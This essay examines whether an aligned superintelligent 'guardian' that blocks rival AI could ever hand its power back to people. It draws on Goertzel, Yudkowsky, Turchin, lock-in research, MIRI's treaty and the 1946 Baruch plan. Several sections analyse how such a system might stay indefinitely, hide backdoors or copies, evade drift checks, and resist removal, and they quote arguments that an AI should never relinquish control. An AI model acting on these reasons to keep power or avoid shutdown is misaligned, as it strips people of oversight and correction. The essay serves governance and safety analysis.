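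Yudkowsky meant this system as a starting point. It would work out what people would want in its place, which might be another superintelligence, a constitution, or something other than an AI. If the better-informed version of humanity did not want a system acting on its wishes, it would replace itself or shut down in an orderly way. It would also fail safely if it found humanity's wishes too chaotic to predict. Yudkowsky imagined people living under it "not forever, but to give humanity a breathing space to grow up". As people became wiser, their actual votes would come closer to what they would want on reflection, and direct voting could gradually take over.

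The 2004 text allows the first system to end itself, but it sets no date and doesn't guarantee that it will. The system would leave when an idealized humanity wanted it to, and the system itself would work out what that humanity wanted. Living people would have trouble checking its answer. Yudkowsky guesses that arguing with them or showing them its reasoning would hurt them, because they need to develop their own philosophies. If rivals were still a danger, the idealized humanity would know this and would presumably keep the guardian or replace it with something else.

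This design deals with Goertzel's "Oops" better than the Nanny does. Yudkowsky complains that other proposals for AI goals never include an emergency exit in case the programmers chose wrongly. In his design, if people would come to regret a rule, that counts as a reason to change it now. But the exit may fail if the system's method of predicting their wishes is wrong, so he considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no. Until the final launch, the programmers could also switch the system off, but not steer it. After that, they would have no special role.

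Yudkowsky called parts of the essay obsolete when he published it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* later presents the idea as something to try only if one is "extremely confident" of being able to align an AI with complicated goals. The makers of the first aligned superintelligence might have good reason for that confidence, or they might only have aligned it with much simpler goals.

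### Less intelligent guardians

Designers could limit the guardian's abilities as well as its time. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) distinguish local solutions, which make one AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. An aligned first superintelligence is a local solution, and the dilemma is whether it can leave a global solution in place when it steps back.

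"Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem" sorts global solutions into four groups. People could prevent advanced AI altogether, the first AI could stop all others, many AI systems could keep one another in check, or people could become part of the AI, for instance by enhancing their own minds with it. The AI Nanny belongs to the second group.

Turchin and colleagues also describe four versions of it. The least intelligent is a surveillance network that does little more than enforce a ban on self-improving AI. Another relies on a huge store of data and models instead of flexible reasoning, and would probably come from an international project. A third is a police force of narrow AI programs, each good at only certain tasks. The most intelligent is Goertzel's, which they think would be as hard to control as any other strong AI. They hope a weaker system could follow a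 "Goldilocks' path", capable enough to control research but still controllable by people.

They suggest that the version built on stored data could be too large to escape onto the internet and too opaque to improve itself. The size argument looks weaker now that the largest open models fit on a portable drive. Opacity would also make it hard for people to check what the guardian was doing.

Turchin develops the police version in *Narrow AI Nanny*. He assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, but that people need powerful AI to stop others from building one. Narrow AI seems to solve this problem, because its power comes from data and other resources rather than general intelligence. In his plan, a state gains a lead in narrow AI that it knows to be decisive and uses it to take over the world. The state then sets up surveillance without blind spots and either bans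 advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly and safely. He thinks the secret services of the United States or China are most likely to gain such a lead, which might last no more than a year.

Turchin does not recommend this. A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war, and a successful one could become a corrupt totalitarian government. He would prefer countries to form a committee under the United Nations to prevent global risks, but even the committee would need AI police to monitor research.

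If an aligned superintelligence built the monitoring network for a treaty's inspectors before it shut down, no state would have to take over the world, but everyone else would depend on the people who ran the network not to abuse it. Goertzel considers a similar danger, that the Nanny's developers might secretly make it obey only them. He replies that they would have a reason not to try, because others who suspected them might capture and torture them for the password. His more useful suggestion is that an open, international and democratic project would lower the risk.

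Turchin also notes that a world government might fail to foresee new dangers if it didn't develop more advanced AI, but if it did, it would again face the problem of controlling that AI.

### A human as guardian

In a working draft, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin proposes giving the job to an uploaded person. The upload would have human values and understand instructions in context, and its makers could follow its thoughts as an inner monologue. It would also struggle to make itself much smarter, because its code would be messy and far too large to hold in mind. The candidate might prepare for years by studying moral philosophy, programming and AI safety.

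Turchin also lists what could go wrong. Most people would not want to be switched off when the task was finished. People also tend to abuse power, and their moods change and they sometimes have mental illnesses. The upload might feel like a prisoner or a slave, and keeping it in the job might actually be slavery. He suggests that its makers could test it extensively and surround it with narrow AI to correct bad behaviour.

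Goertzel could dismiss the saying about power and corruption because the Nanny would not have a human mind, but the objection does apply to an upload, which would have one. A fixed term would also be much longer for the upload. At 1,000 times normal speed, which Turchin mentions as a possibility, it would experience a 200-year term as 200,000 years, and nobody knows what a human mind would want after even 20,000.

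Turchin doubts that uploading will arrive soon enough, since after decades researchers still could not model the nervous system of a tiny worm. He thinks a simplified model of a human mind is more plausible, as is a group of people with narrow AI inside an agency such as the US National Security Agency. The agency would keep its power even if its staff retired and were replaced.

### Could a weak guardian stop a strong rival?

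Goertzel asks how the Nanny would recognise and stop a technology smarter than itself. He answers by comparing it to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The comparison is reasonable as long as people work unaided. But researchers could use AI tools that kept improving, while the Nanny's makers would have stopped it from rapidly improving itself. To keep its lead, the Nanny would also have to limit the intelligence of any system it allowed people to use.

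A narrow guardian or an upload would have even less chance against a finished superintelligence, so it would have to catch projects before they succeeded. Over a long term, it could miss very few dangerous ones. If there were ten attempts a year and one in ten was dangerous, there would be 200 dangerous attempts in 200 years. For a 90% chance that none gets through, the guardian could miss only about one in 1,900. If it could also defeat 19 out of 20 missed rivals before they did serious harm, it could miss about one in 95.

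The less able a guardian is to fight a rival, the more closely it has to watch people. As training gets cheaper, it might eventually have to monitor their homes and private conversations.

Surveillance on that scale gives the guardian great power even if it has no robots. Turchin's list of ways to gain world domination includes finding all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, learning the codes that disable them and blackmailing its leaders. He observes that some systems of this kind could turn directly into AI police. It could also happen the other way round, since police who could see everything would already have much of what they needed to take over.

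Designers could reduce this power by having the network examine everything but report only evidence of forbidden AI work. Its operators would then learn little else, as long as they could not change what it reported. But someone would have to change the network to adapt it to new methods of building AI.

Another option is to let everyone see what the guardian sees. Goertzel cites David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, which argues that people will soon be able to watch everything everyone else does, and Turchin suggests that universal transparency might replace a central police force. The watchers could not hide their own abuses, and no one would have exclusive access to other people's secrets. But anyone who could see inside every laboratory could also learn how to build a rival superintelligence.

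## Why would the guardian's role be hard to give up?

Whatever limits its makers set, someone eventually has to end a guardian's role. A human ruler who refuses to leave usually wants something, such as wealth or safety from old enemies. A guardian might want nothing for itself and still find good reason to stay each time it considered leaving. Some of those reasons apply even if its judgement and intentions are perfect, while others matter only if it has a flaw or people can't tell whether it has one.

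### Reasons that need no flaw

If the guardian stays, it can still leave later, but leaving may be permanent. Staying a year too long deprives people of a year of freedom, but if the guardian leaves too early, a rival may kill everyone before anybody can bring it back. Suppose it is 95% sure that people can cope without it. Waiting a year for better evidence seems a small loss next to a 5% chance of exposing them to a catastrophe, and the comparison will look much the same the next year. A guardian that reasoned this way every year could stay for a thousand years without anyone having decided that it should.

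*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes how a permanent order could come about by similar steps. A group in power might at first invest only in enough stability to last a few decades, then use those decades to extend it to a few hundred years. There might be no single moment when anyone locked the order in. So although a guardian can reconsider each year whether to stay, the choice may become harder to reverse over time.

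A successful guardian also gets little evidence that the danger is over. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger has passed, and that if it hasn't, an unguarded world faces a 5% risk of catastrophe each year. Without a guardian, a world still in danger would have only an 8% chance of going 50 years without a catastrophe, so 50 such years would raise the probability that the danger had passed from 50% to 93%. But if a guardian cuts the yearly risk to 0.1%, even a world still in danger has a 95% chance of going 50 years without a catastrophe, and the probability rises only to 51%.

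The guardian could also count the projects it stopped. If it had stopped ten a year at first and none in the past decade, the danger might be fading, or people might have given up only because they expected to be stopped. The guardian could hold drills in which human inspectors searched for mock projects without its help. The drills would show how good the inspectors were, but not how many people would try to build a rival if the guardian had really gone, because anyone waiting for it to leave would ignore a drill.

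Knowledge and hardware accumulate over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed to train a given system falls by a factor of about 3 a year. If that continued, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two in ten years. The trend may well slow, especially if the guardian restricts research, but people will not forget what they already know, and they will probably own more chips.

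Dangers other than rival AI may grow too. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar, and they note that drone swarms currently cost much less to build than to defend against. Even if a guardian had stayed only to block rival AI, people might come to rely on it to stop these other dangers as well. Goertzel compares his AI Nanny to government, which he thinks people need now but did not need in the Stone Age, when there were few people and few dangerous technologies. If the comparison holds, people will need a guardian more as technology advances.

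To stay ahead, the guardian has to improve itself or hold everyone else back. Finnveden and colleagues observe that a dominant institution might have to use the most advanced AI in existence, possibly by banning anything better. If the guardian keeps improving, people will understand it less and find it harder to remove. If it freezes progress instead, they will miss out on more medicines and other inventions each decade.

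Technology can also make people safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention indoor ultraviolet lamps and systems for tracking new diseases, and they cite evidence that societies invest more in safety as they get richer. A rival could therefore become easier to build but less likely to succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect a burst of technological progress to raise the yearly risk of catastrophe for many years, so a guardian that hoped to leave once defences had caught up might have to wait a long time.

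People may also lose the ability to do the guardian's job, because the better the guardian does it, the less reason they have to practise. Imagine an international agency that inspects data centres for illegal training runs. The guardian always finds the runs first, so after 20 years the inspectors have never caught anyone, and a finance minister questions their funding. After 50 years, nobody at the agency has worked on a real case. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a broader version of this problem, drawn from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in which people voluntarily hand over one task after another to more competent AI systems until they have little influence left.

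Keeping the old skills might not be enough if the world speeds up in the meantime. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Inspectors trained before the guardian took over might be unprepared for the technology of a century later. The guardian could slow this decline by leaving some real work to people, but they would then make some real mistakes.

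These pressures can arise even if the guardian is neither selfish nor mistaken. An aligned guardian could notice all of them and plan its exit accordingly, for instance by setting aside time and resources for human inspectors. But that would make people somewhat less safe in the short run, so each year the guardian would again have a reason to put it off.

### A judge in its own case

The guardian will usually know more than anyone else about how dangerous the world would be without it. If it overestimates the danger tenfold, it may keep its role for centuries too long, and people who can't see its evidence will struggle to prove it wrong.

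A guardian that underestimated the danger from rival superintelligences would already have stepped back, perhaps with terrible results. So if people are still living under a guardian after several centuries, that is some evidence that it exaggerates the danger or underestimates the risk it poses.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways for an AI institution to check whether its systems' goals have changed. It could start several fresh copies of the original system, tell them the facts in different orders, and see whether they reach the same decision. It could also have copies that know less question the ones that know more. These checks might catch a change since launch, but they would miss a mistake the original system also makes, because every fresh copy would repeat it.

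The checks could prevent the guardian from leaving. Suppose after 80 years of watching people, it concludes they no longer need it. The fresh copies, which know mainly the dangerous world in which it was launched, strongly disagree. The institution might take this as a sign that the guardian's goals had drifted and reset it to an earlier version, which would then need another 80 years to reach the same conclusion. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can suppress changes that come from learning and reflection, which many people would want to keep.

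### A promise that nobody can enforce

Suppose the guardian announces at the start that it will leave in 2100. In 2099 it is still stronger than everyone else combined, so nobody can make it go.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar problem between two countries racing to build superintelligence. Before either has won, each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything, so both have a reason to agree to share. Once one has won, it no longer has an incentive to give anything up. The same can happen within a country. Almost everyone may agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but the people who turn out to be able to seize it will work to protect their advantage.

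This argument assumes that the winner is selfish, and an aligned guardian would not be. Even so, a guardian that served people's good rather than their wishes might break its promise if it foresaw a catastrophe in 2101. People would then have trouble telling whether it had stayed to protect them or to keep its power. Those who had helped build the guardian, or could influence it, might also benefit from its staying and tell everyone that it was right to stay.

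People have sometimes brought rulers down by refusing to cooperate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators depend on supporters who can abandon them, but that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would end this dependence. According to Finnveden and colleagues, if AI systems loyal to an institution did every essential job, the rest of the population could not seriously harm that institution just by refusing to cooperate. A general strike against a guardian that ran its own power stations and factories would mostly hurt the strikers.

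The guardian might be able to commit in advance to giving up its role. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could make very strong and lasting commitments possible. For example, two countries could verifiably constrain their automated armies to obey a treaty between them. A guardian could similarly build its departure into its own design and let people inspect the result. But the inspectors would have to understand a superintelligence well enough to know that it could not break the commitment. An unbreakable commitment could also last even if everyone involved came to regret it, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note of such agreements.

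### How long could it stay?

A guardian that nobody could remove might last much longer than any human government. Finnveden and colleagues write that governments have fallen because foreign armies invaded, leaders died, new technologies favoured new values, or supporters rebelled. An AI institution that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies, except possibly alien civilizations, and its members would not have to age or rebel.

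Finnveden and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. Their main claim is that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI systems and let it defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless those goals required it to stop.

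The institution would first have to preserve a record of its goals. Computers can do this by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. If each copy had a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, independently of the others, the chance that most of three copies would go wrong is about 3 in 10,000. With five copies, it falls to about 1 in 100,000. The record could include entire artificial minds, which could judge situations nobody had foreseen when the institution began. Copies stored far apart would survive a local disaster such as an earthquake. The institution could also survive most global disasters, because asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten civilization mainly by blocking sunlight, and computers can run on nuclear power.

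The guardian would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. At the extreme, a separate AI system would watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022, $10 an hour could rent computing power at least roughly comparable to a human brain's. At that price, watching one person all day would cost nearly $90,000 a year, but the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

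It is less certain that the institution's goals would stay the same as its AI systems learned about the world. The systems could become confused about how an old goal applied to new circumstances, and Finnveden and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out every source of change. They are most confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, partly because it could prevent many kinds of change by halting progress altogether. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a much fuller case than earlier writing on the subject. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, from 2021, Holden Karnofsky called his own discussion of such stability "pretty hand-wavy". But *AGI and Lock-in* argues only that lasting institutions are feasible and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build one.

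The same technology could also preserve a guardian's commitment to leave. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes. A guardian designed this way might still obey a vote to dismiss it, even a million years later. But if its makers left out such a rule or worded it badly, that mistake could last just as long.

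### Comparing the costs

A simple model shows when an honest guardian should leave. Let c be the yearly harm from having a guardian, including lost freedom and forgone technology, and let L be the harm from a catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe is h if the guardian leaves. If it stays, g is the yearly risk that it fails and a catastrophe follows. Future harm is discounted at a rate of r a year.

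If the guardian leaves, the chance that no catastrophe has happened after t years is exp(−ht), and discounting multiplies a loss at that time by exp(−rt). The expected loss during a short interval dt is therefore hL·exp(−(h + r)t)dt. Adding up all the intervals gives

cost of leaving = hL/(h + r).

If it stays, people pay c each year until it fails and lose L when it does, so the same method gives

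cost of staying = (c + gL)/(g + r).

Suppose c is 1 and L is 10,000, so a catastrophe is as bad as 10,000 years of guardianship, before discounting. Let h be 0.001, a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, and let r be 0.01, so harm about 70 years away counts half as much as harm today. The expected loss from leaving is then about 909. The expected loss from staying is only 100 if the guardian never fails, but 1,000 if g is also 0.001. So a guardian will stay if it is certain it will never fail, but should leave if it thinks a catastrophe is as likely with it as without it.

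The two costs are equal when

g = h − c(h + r)/(rL),

which is about 0.00089 here. When a catastrophe is so much worse than a year of guardianship, the choice depends almost entirely on whether the guardian is safer than the world it would leave behind.

The guardian can have reason to leave without being sure that it is unsafe. Suppose it thinks it is probably flawless but might have a hidden defect that would make g equal to 0.01. If it stayed with the defect, the loss would be 5,050. If it thought the probability of the defect was above about 16%, the average loss from staying would exceed 909 and it should leave. Doubt about its own reliability is therefore the strongest reason for it to go. But some defects might also make it overconfident, and a guardian with one of those would be the least likely to act on such doubts.

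Waiting is also tempting in the model. Suppose a flawless guardian could find out within ten years whether the danger was over. Waiting would leave people worse off by about 10 in the model's units, so the guardian should leave at once only if it was already about 99% sure that they were safe. If the ten years passed without an answer and it expected one within another ten, it would make the same choice again.

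If the guardian stays when it should leave, the delay can even make staying the right decision later. With g and h both at 0.001, the guardian should leave at once, since the loss is 909 if it leaves and 1,000 if it stays. Suppose it stays anyway, and after 50 years people have lost so many skills that h has doubled. The loss from leaving is then about 1,670, so the guardian should stay, although people would have been better off if it had left at the start.

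Much depends on how bad it is to live under a guardian. If c were 10 instead of 1, even a flawless guardian should leave, because the harm from staying would total 1,000. People who see dependence on a master's goodwill as a serious wrong might choose a value that high. Others might think it absurd to accept any risk of extinction for a freedom they would hardly notice.

The model simplifies by assuming that the risks stay constant, that leaving is final, that a catastrophe is equally bad whatever causes it, and that freedom and survival can be measured on one scale. It also treats L as fixed. As the discount rate r approaches zero, the loss from staying forever grows without limit, while the loss from leaving never exceeds L. When r is below about 0.0001, leaving is the better choice in the model even for a flawless guardian. That conclusion is wrong if a catastrophe would end a future lasting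 millions of years, because L should then be much larger when the discount rate is low.

### Should it stay for good?

If the decision depends on the guardian's reliability, it matters whether holding power for a long time makes the guardian less reliable. Goertzel thinks corruption by power is a trait of people, not of intelligent systems in general. If he is right, g doesn't rise just because the guardian has been in charge for a long time. But g could still be too high from the start if the makers chose the wrong goals.

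*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay from August 2026, disputes that secure power corrupts people. It is about one person, or a few, commanding an obedient superintelligence, not a guardian that governs itself. It argues that past rulers behaved badly largely because they feared rivals, relied on flatterers for information and needed other people's labour. Russian nobles, for instance, would have impoverished themselves by freeing their serfs. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no such reason to exploit anyone, and could make everybody rich at almost no cost. The essay also argues that most people would become better over decades or centuries if they had honest advice and nothing to fear.

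The author puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99%, and the risk of a very bad one at 1–10%. In the cost model, suppose that the very bad outcome is an immediate catastrophe, and that otherwise the ruler never fails and costs people 1 a year. Keeping the ruler would then cost about 200 if the risk is 1% and about 1,090 if it is 10%, compared with 909 for leaving people unguarded. So even on the author's figures, the case for concentrated power depends on where in the range the risk lies.

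The evidence for those figures is thin. The author describes the support from psychology as indirect, admits to knowing about late Russian serfdom only from asking AI models, and stresses that nobody has ever held power this secure. The author also trusts the ruler on the grounds that most human minds are basically good, which fits badly with Goertzel's reason for trusting the Nanny, that it would not have a human mind. The essay's argument applies to a self-governing guardian only if its mind is humanlike enough to improve in the same way.

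The essay has a stronger argument against leaving. If many people had AI that could improve itself or invent new weapons, preventing disaster would probably require surveillance of everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI around was meant to avoid. A guardian that left might therefore only make room for a worse one. The essay also predicts that a ruler with secure power would be unlikely to commit to a future course, because that would mean giving up freedom. This is meant to reassure readers that the ruler could still correct early mistakes, but it also suggests that the ruler would be unlikely to make a binding promise to step down.

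In an online discussion about AI and human agency, one commenter argued that a caring AI should never hand over control. We know that children grow up because we have seen it happen many times, but people have talked about becoming wiser throughout recorded history and made little progress. Human institutions already restrict what adults may do, and a superintelligence would probably run things better than those institutions and might allow each person more freedom. The commenter concluded that an AI that wants to do right by people will have to "stay in the saddle", and can give up control only over people who have changed themselves into its equals.

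Others in the discussion thought people could change more than this. One wanted an AI that gave people a safe place to become wiser and gradually withdrew as they did, but agreed that it should stay for good if they couldn't. Another answered that if people did become wiser, they should make that decision themselves. A third objected to choosing between rule by people and rule by AI, and suggested giving each the tasks it could be trusted with.

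The argument for keeping the guardian in its role compares people with the AI, and people may never do better than the AI if it keeps improving. But a guardian can be better than people at preventing catastrophes and still have drawbacks that outweigh this advantage. With the cost model's figures, even a flawless guardian that could keep the risk at zero should step down once people can keep the yearly risk below about 0.01% by themselves.

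## Could people take over the task of stopping rivals?

An aligned superintelligence could hand over its task and leave without exposing anyone to danger if people and their institutions had learned to stop rivals themselves. If one dangerous project started every ten years, they would have to stop 999 out of every 1,000 to keep the yearly risk at 0.01%.

Three ways of finding projects, each of which missed one in ten, would meet that standard if they failed independently. But a group that hides its data centre from satellites will usually try to hide it from electricity inspectors and informers too, so the three methods would tend to miss the same projects.

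### What people would have to do on their own

People would have to detect large training runs, including secret ones. This is feasible as long as leading models need thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft treaty that MIRI has been promoting. It lists sources of evidence that a coalition of states could combine, such as sales records, electricity use, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections.

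People would also have to verify that other countries were complying, because a government that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat too. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were running an existing model or training a new one, and at first they would probably need constant physical access to them.

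People would also have to stop a violator in time once they had found it. Suppose a secret training run takes 90 days. Intelligence agencies notice it on day 40, inspectors need 20 days to confirm it, and governments need another 20 to agree on a response. That leaves ten days to act. If better algorithms cut the necessary computation to a third, the same chips finish in 30 days, before anyone has noticed the run.

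People would have to keep getting better at stopping rivals just to stay as safe as they were. If dangerous training became possible on home computers, Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

After a handover, people would also have to guard whatever the first superintelligence leaves behind, a task most current plans leave out. Scher and colleagues designed their limits for a world in which nobody has trained a dangerous system yet. They write that once someone has, governments must control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which takes more invasive measures. A thief with a copy of the first superintelligence would not need to train one. The superintelligence could remove this danger by destroying every copy of itself, but then nobody could restart it in an emergency.

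### What the guardian could leave behind

A departing superintelligence could help with much of the detection and verification. After years of watching for rivals, it could give inspectors a map of every AI chip in the world, which a human coalition would otherwise have to assemble itself. It could design chips that reliably report what people use them for. It could also build monitoring systems that reveal only forbidden training runs, which would make inspections easier for companies and armies to accept. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions privacy-preserving surveillance of this kind as a way to verify agreements that countries now find hard to enforce.

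The guardian could do less to speed up government decisions. Even with a perfect detector, a president might still be unwilling to impose sanctions on an ally or bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country. The guardian could leave instructions for adapting the detector to new ways of building AI, but people would have to understand the detector well enough to follow them.

People would also have to check that the system's tools gave nobody hidden control. Even an aligned system, if it served people's good rather than their wishes, might build in a back door for emergencies and hide it because people would object. Governments might also suspect that the laboratory that built the system had added one.

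Back doors can be very hard to find, even when humans make them. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described how to corrupt a compiler, the program that translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. His compiler added a back door whenever it translated the program that checks passwords. When it translated a new version of itself, it added the same trick to that version, so the code that programmers could read showed no sign of the back door. Back doors can be even harder to find in machine learning models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains a model can plant a back door that no practical amount of testing its answers would reveal.

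People could reduce the risk by accepting designs instead of finished machines and building them in their own factories. Rival countries could examine the same design separately, and each would want to expose a trick that favoured another. The superintelligence could also supply a mathematical proof that a program does only what its specification allows. People can check even a very long proof with a short, simple program, without having to trust the superintelligence. But the proof would not show that the specification was wise or that the hardware would run the program correctly.

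All these methods work best on simple tools. A sensor that measures the electricity entering a building is easy to understand but also fairly easy to fool. A neural network that recognises illegal research from millions of small clues might catch far more, but nobody could be sure what else it did. If people insisted on tools they could check, they would have to accept weaker ones, and the guardian might then judge that they were not ready for it to leave.

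A back door that only the guardian could open would be harmless if the guardian shut down and left no copy or successor. But people would have to know that it had left none, and a superintelligence would be better at hiding a copy than they would be at finding one.

### The offer of 1946

The United States was in a similar position after the Second World War. It was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it knew that others would learn to make them.

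The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the US government released in March 1946, proposed that an international authority should control the uranium mines and run all the dangerous atomic plants itself. The report came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and its board of consultants under David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much to shape the board's thinking. The report rejected a simple ban enforced by inspectors because the same plants can produce fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge the operators' intentions. Under the proposal, any country that secretly mined or enriched uranium would be breaking the rules, whatever it said about its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that nobody could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the nearest ones.

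Scher and colleagues apply much the same idea to chips. They would ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (Nvidia AI chips), or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An inspector who found a larger hidden cluster would not need to work out what its owner meant to do with it.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, which he did at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added penalties for violators, and he insisted that no country be able to escape them by using its Security Council veto. The United States would give up its advantage in stages. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

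Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first agree to ban atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had, within three months. They would work out the system of control afterwards.

Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while trusting the United States to complete the last stage. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to disarm while trusting inspectors who did not yet exist. The Soviet government also refused to give up the veto, because countries friendly to the United States held a majority and could have voted to punish it.

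On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the talks ended without agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence agencies had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about other dangerous inventions. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when people fear for their survival, but that this support can be weak or cynical. A government may back a plan partly because it expects its rival to refuse. They also think secrecy is likely to be important and perhaps harmful. So, as with the vote of ten to none, a show of enthusiasm for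 a handover would not prove that people are ready for one.

### Would a guardian do better than Baruch?

The dispute over the order of events would return in any handover. Someone might build a rival if the guardian gave up its power before human institutions worked, but if it waited, people would have to trust it to give up that power later. It could hand over in stages, for instance by letting people inspect one continent while it watched the rest, and each successful stage would give both sides more reason for confidence. But it would still have to give up the power to overrule everyone at some point, and that step would probably come last, as with the American bombs.

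A guardian would have some advantages that Baruch lacked. In mid-1946 the United States had only about nine atomic bombs. It could not have stopped the Soviet project without starting a war, so its offer lost value as Soviet scientists made progress. A guardian could block rivals throughout the talks and repeat its offer for decades. It also would not be a country bargaining for its own advantage, although other governments might see it as a tool of the country whose laboratory built it.

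Other differences make the handover harder. The failure to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946 led to an arms race, but people survived it. A single hostile superintelligence might leave nobody to try a different policy. The materials for building one are also likely to get harder to control. Unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about a factor of 3 each year, and the trained model can be copied onto a portable drive.

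Even after disarming, the United States would have kept an advantage over other countries, because its scientists still knew how to make the bomb and could have rebuilt the arsenal faster than a newcomer could build one. A guardian that left a spare copy of itself would keep a similar advantage. People might want the copy as insurance, but whoever held it could restore the guardian's power.

### A treaty with inspectors

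MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed proposal for an institution that could succeed a guardian, although MIRI wrote it to prevent superintelligence, not to take over from one that already exists. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. The two countries would be the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement, and the council could admit other powerful states. MIRI wants few parties to have to approve a change, so that the coalition can alter its rules quickly.

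The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and be monitored, while smaller ones would need no permission. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit is below what was used to train some models that people already use.

Those limits would soon stop working if research continued freely. If the computation needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation system with 10²² operations in a little over four years, without needing approval for the run. If the factor were only 1.2, it would take about 25 years. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on general AI too. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could keep track of them through interviews,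 whistleblowers and intelligence work. They dislike restricting research but see no other way to sustain a long halt.

If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then try other ways of disrupting the project. None of this depends on advanced AI. The inspectors would use tamper-resistant chips when these became available, but people would still make the judgements.

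Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and people had strong protections against misuse. If a guardian handed the task to such a coalition, somebody would already have solved alignment at least once. The treaty would then mainly have to prevent misuse and careless building, and because these dangers have no obvious end, the halt could become permanent.

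The treaty might also give people too little warning. Since it would leave existing chips in use, a country that abandoned it could start a large training run quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild, but people would lose many useful services. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and rely on inspection. A coalition taking over from a guardian might choose differently, because the guardian's departure would be an obvious moment to cheat.

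Other researchers have focused on how to stop dangerous AI development, whatever treaty governments adopt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes technical measures that would let governments order a coordinated halt. It leaves open when they should order one and how long it should last. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes hard limits on the computation that anyone may use to train or run an AI. Governments would set the limits by law and enforce them partly through security features inside the chips. He would lift them only if humanity as a whole deliberately chose to build something more powerful, but nobody has a procedure for making that choice.

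### Ten years of delay

*AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, proposes a shorter delay. The project is a non-profit research group whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario, "Plan A", is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments act in time to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

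The two governments would enforce the delay together. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, calls their joint regulatory regime its "linchpin". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would slow research, make laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. They would also ban runaway self-improvement by AI, verify each other's compliance and try to keep the arrangement reversible.

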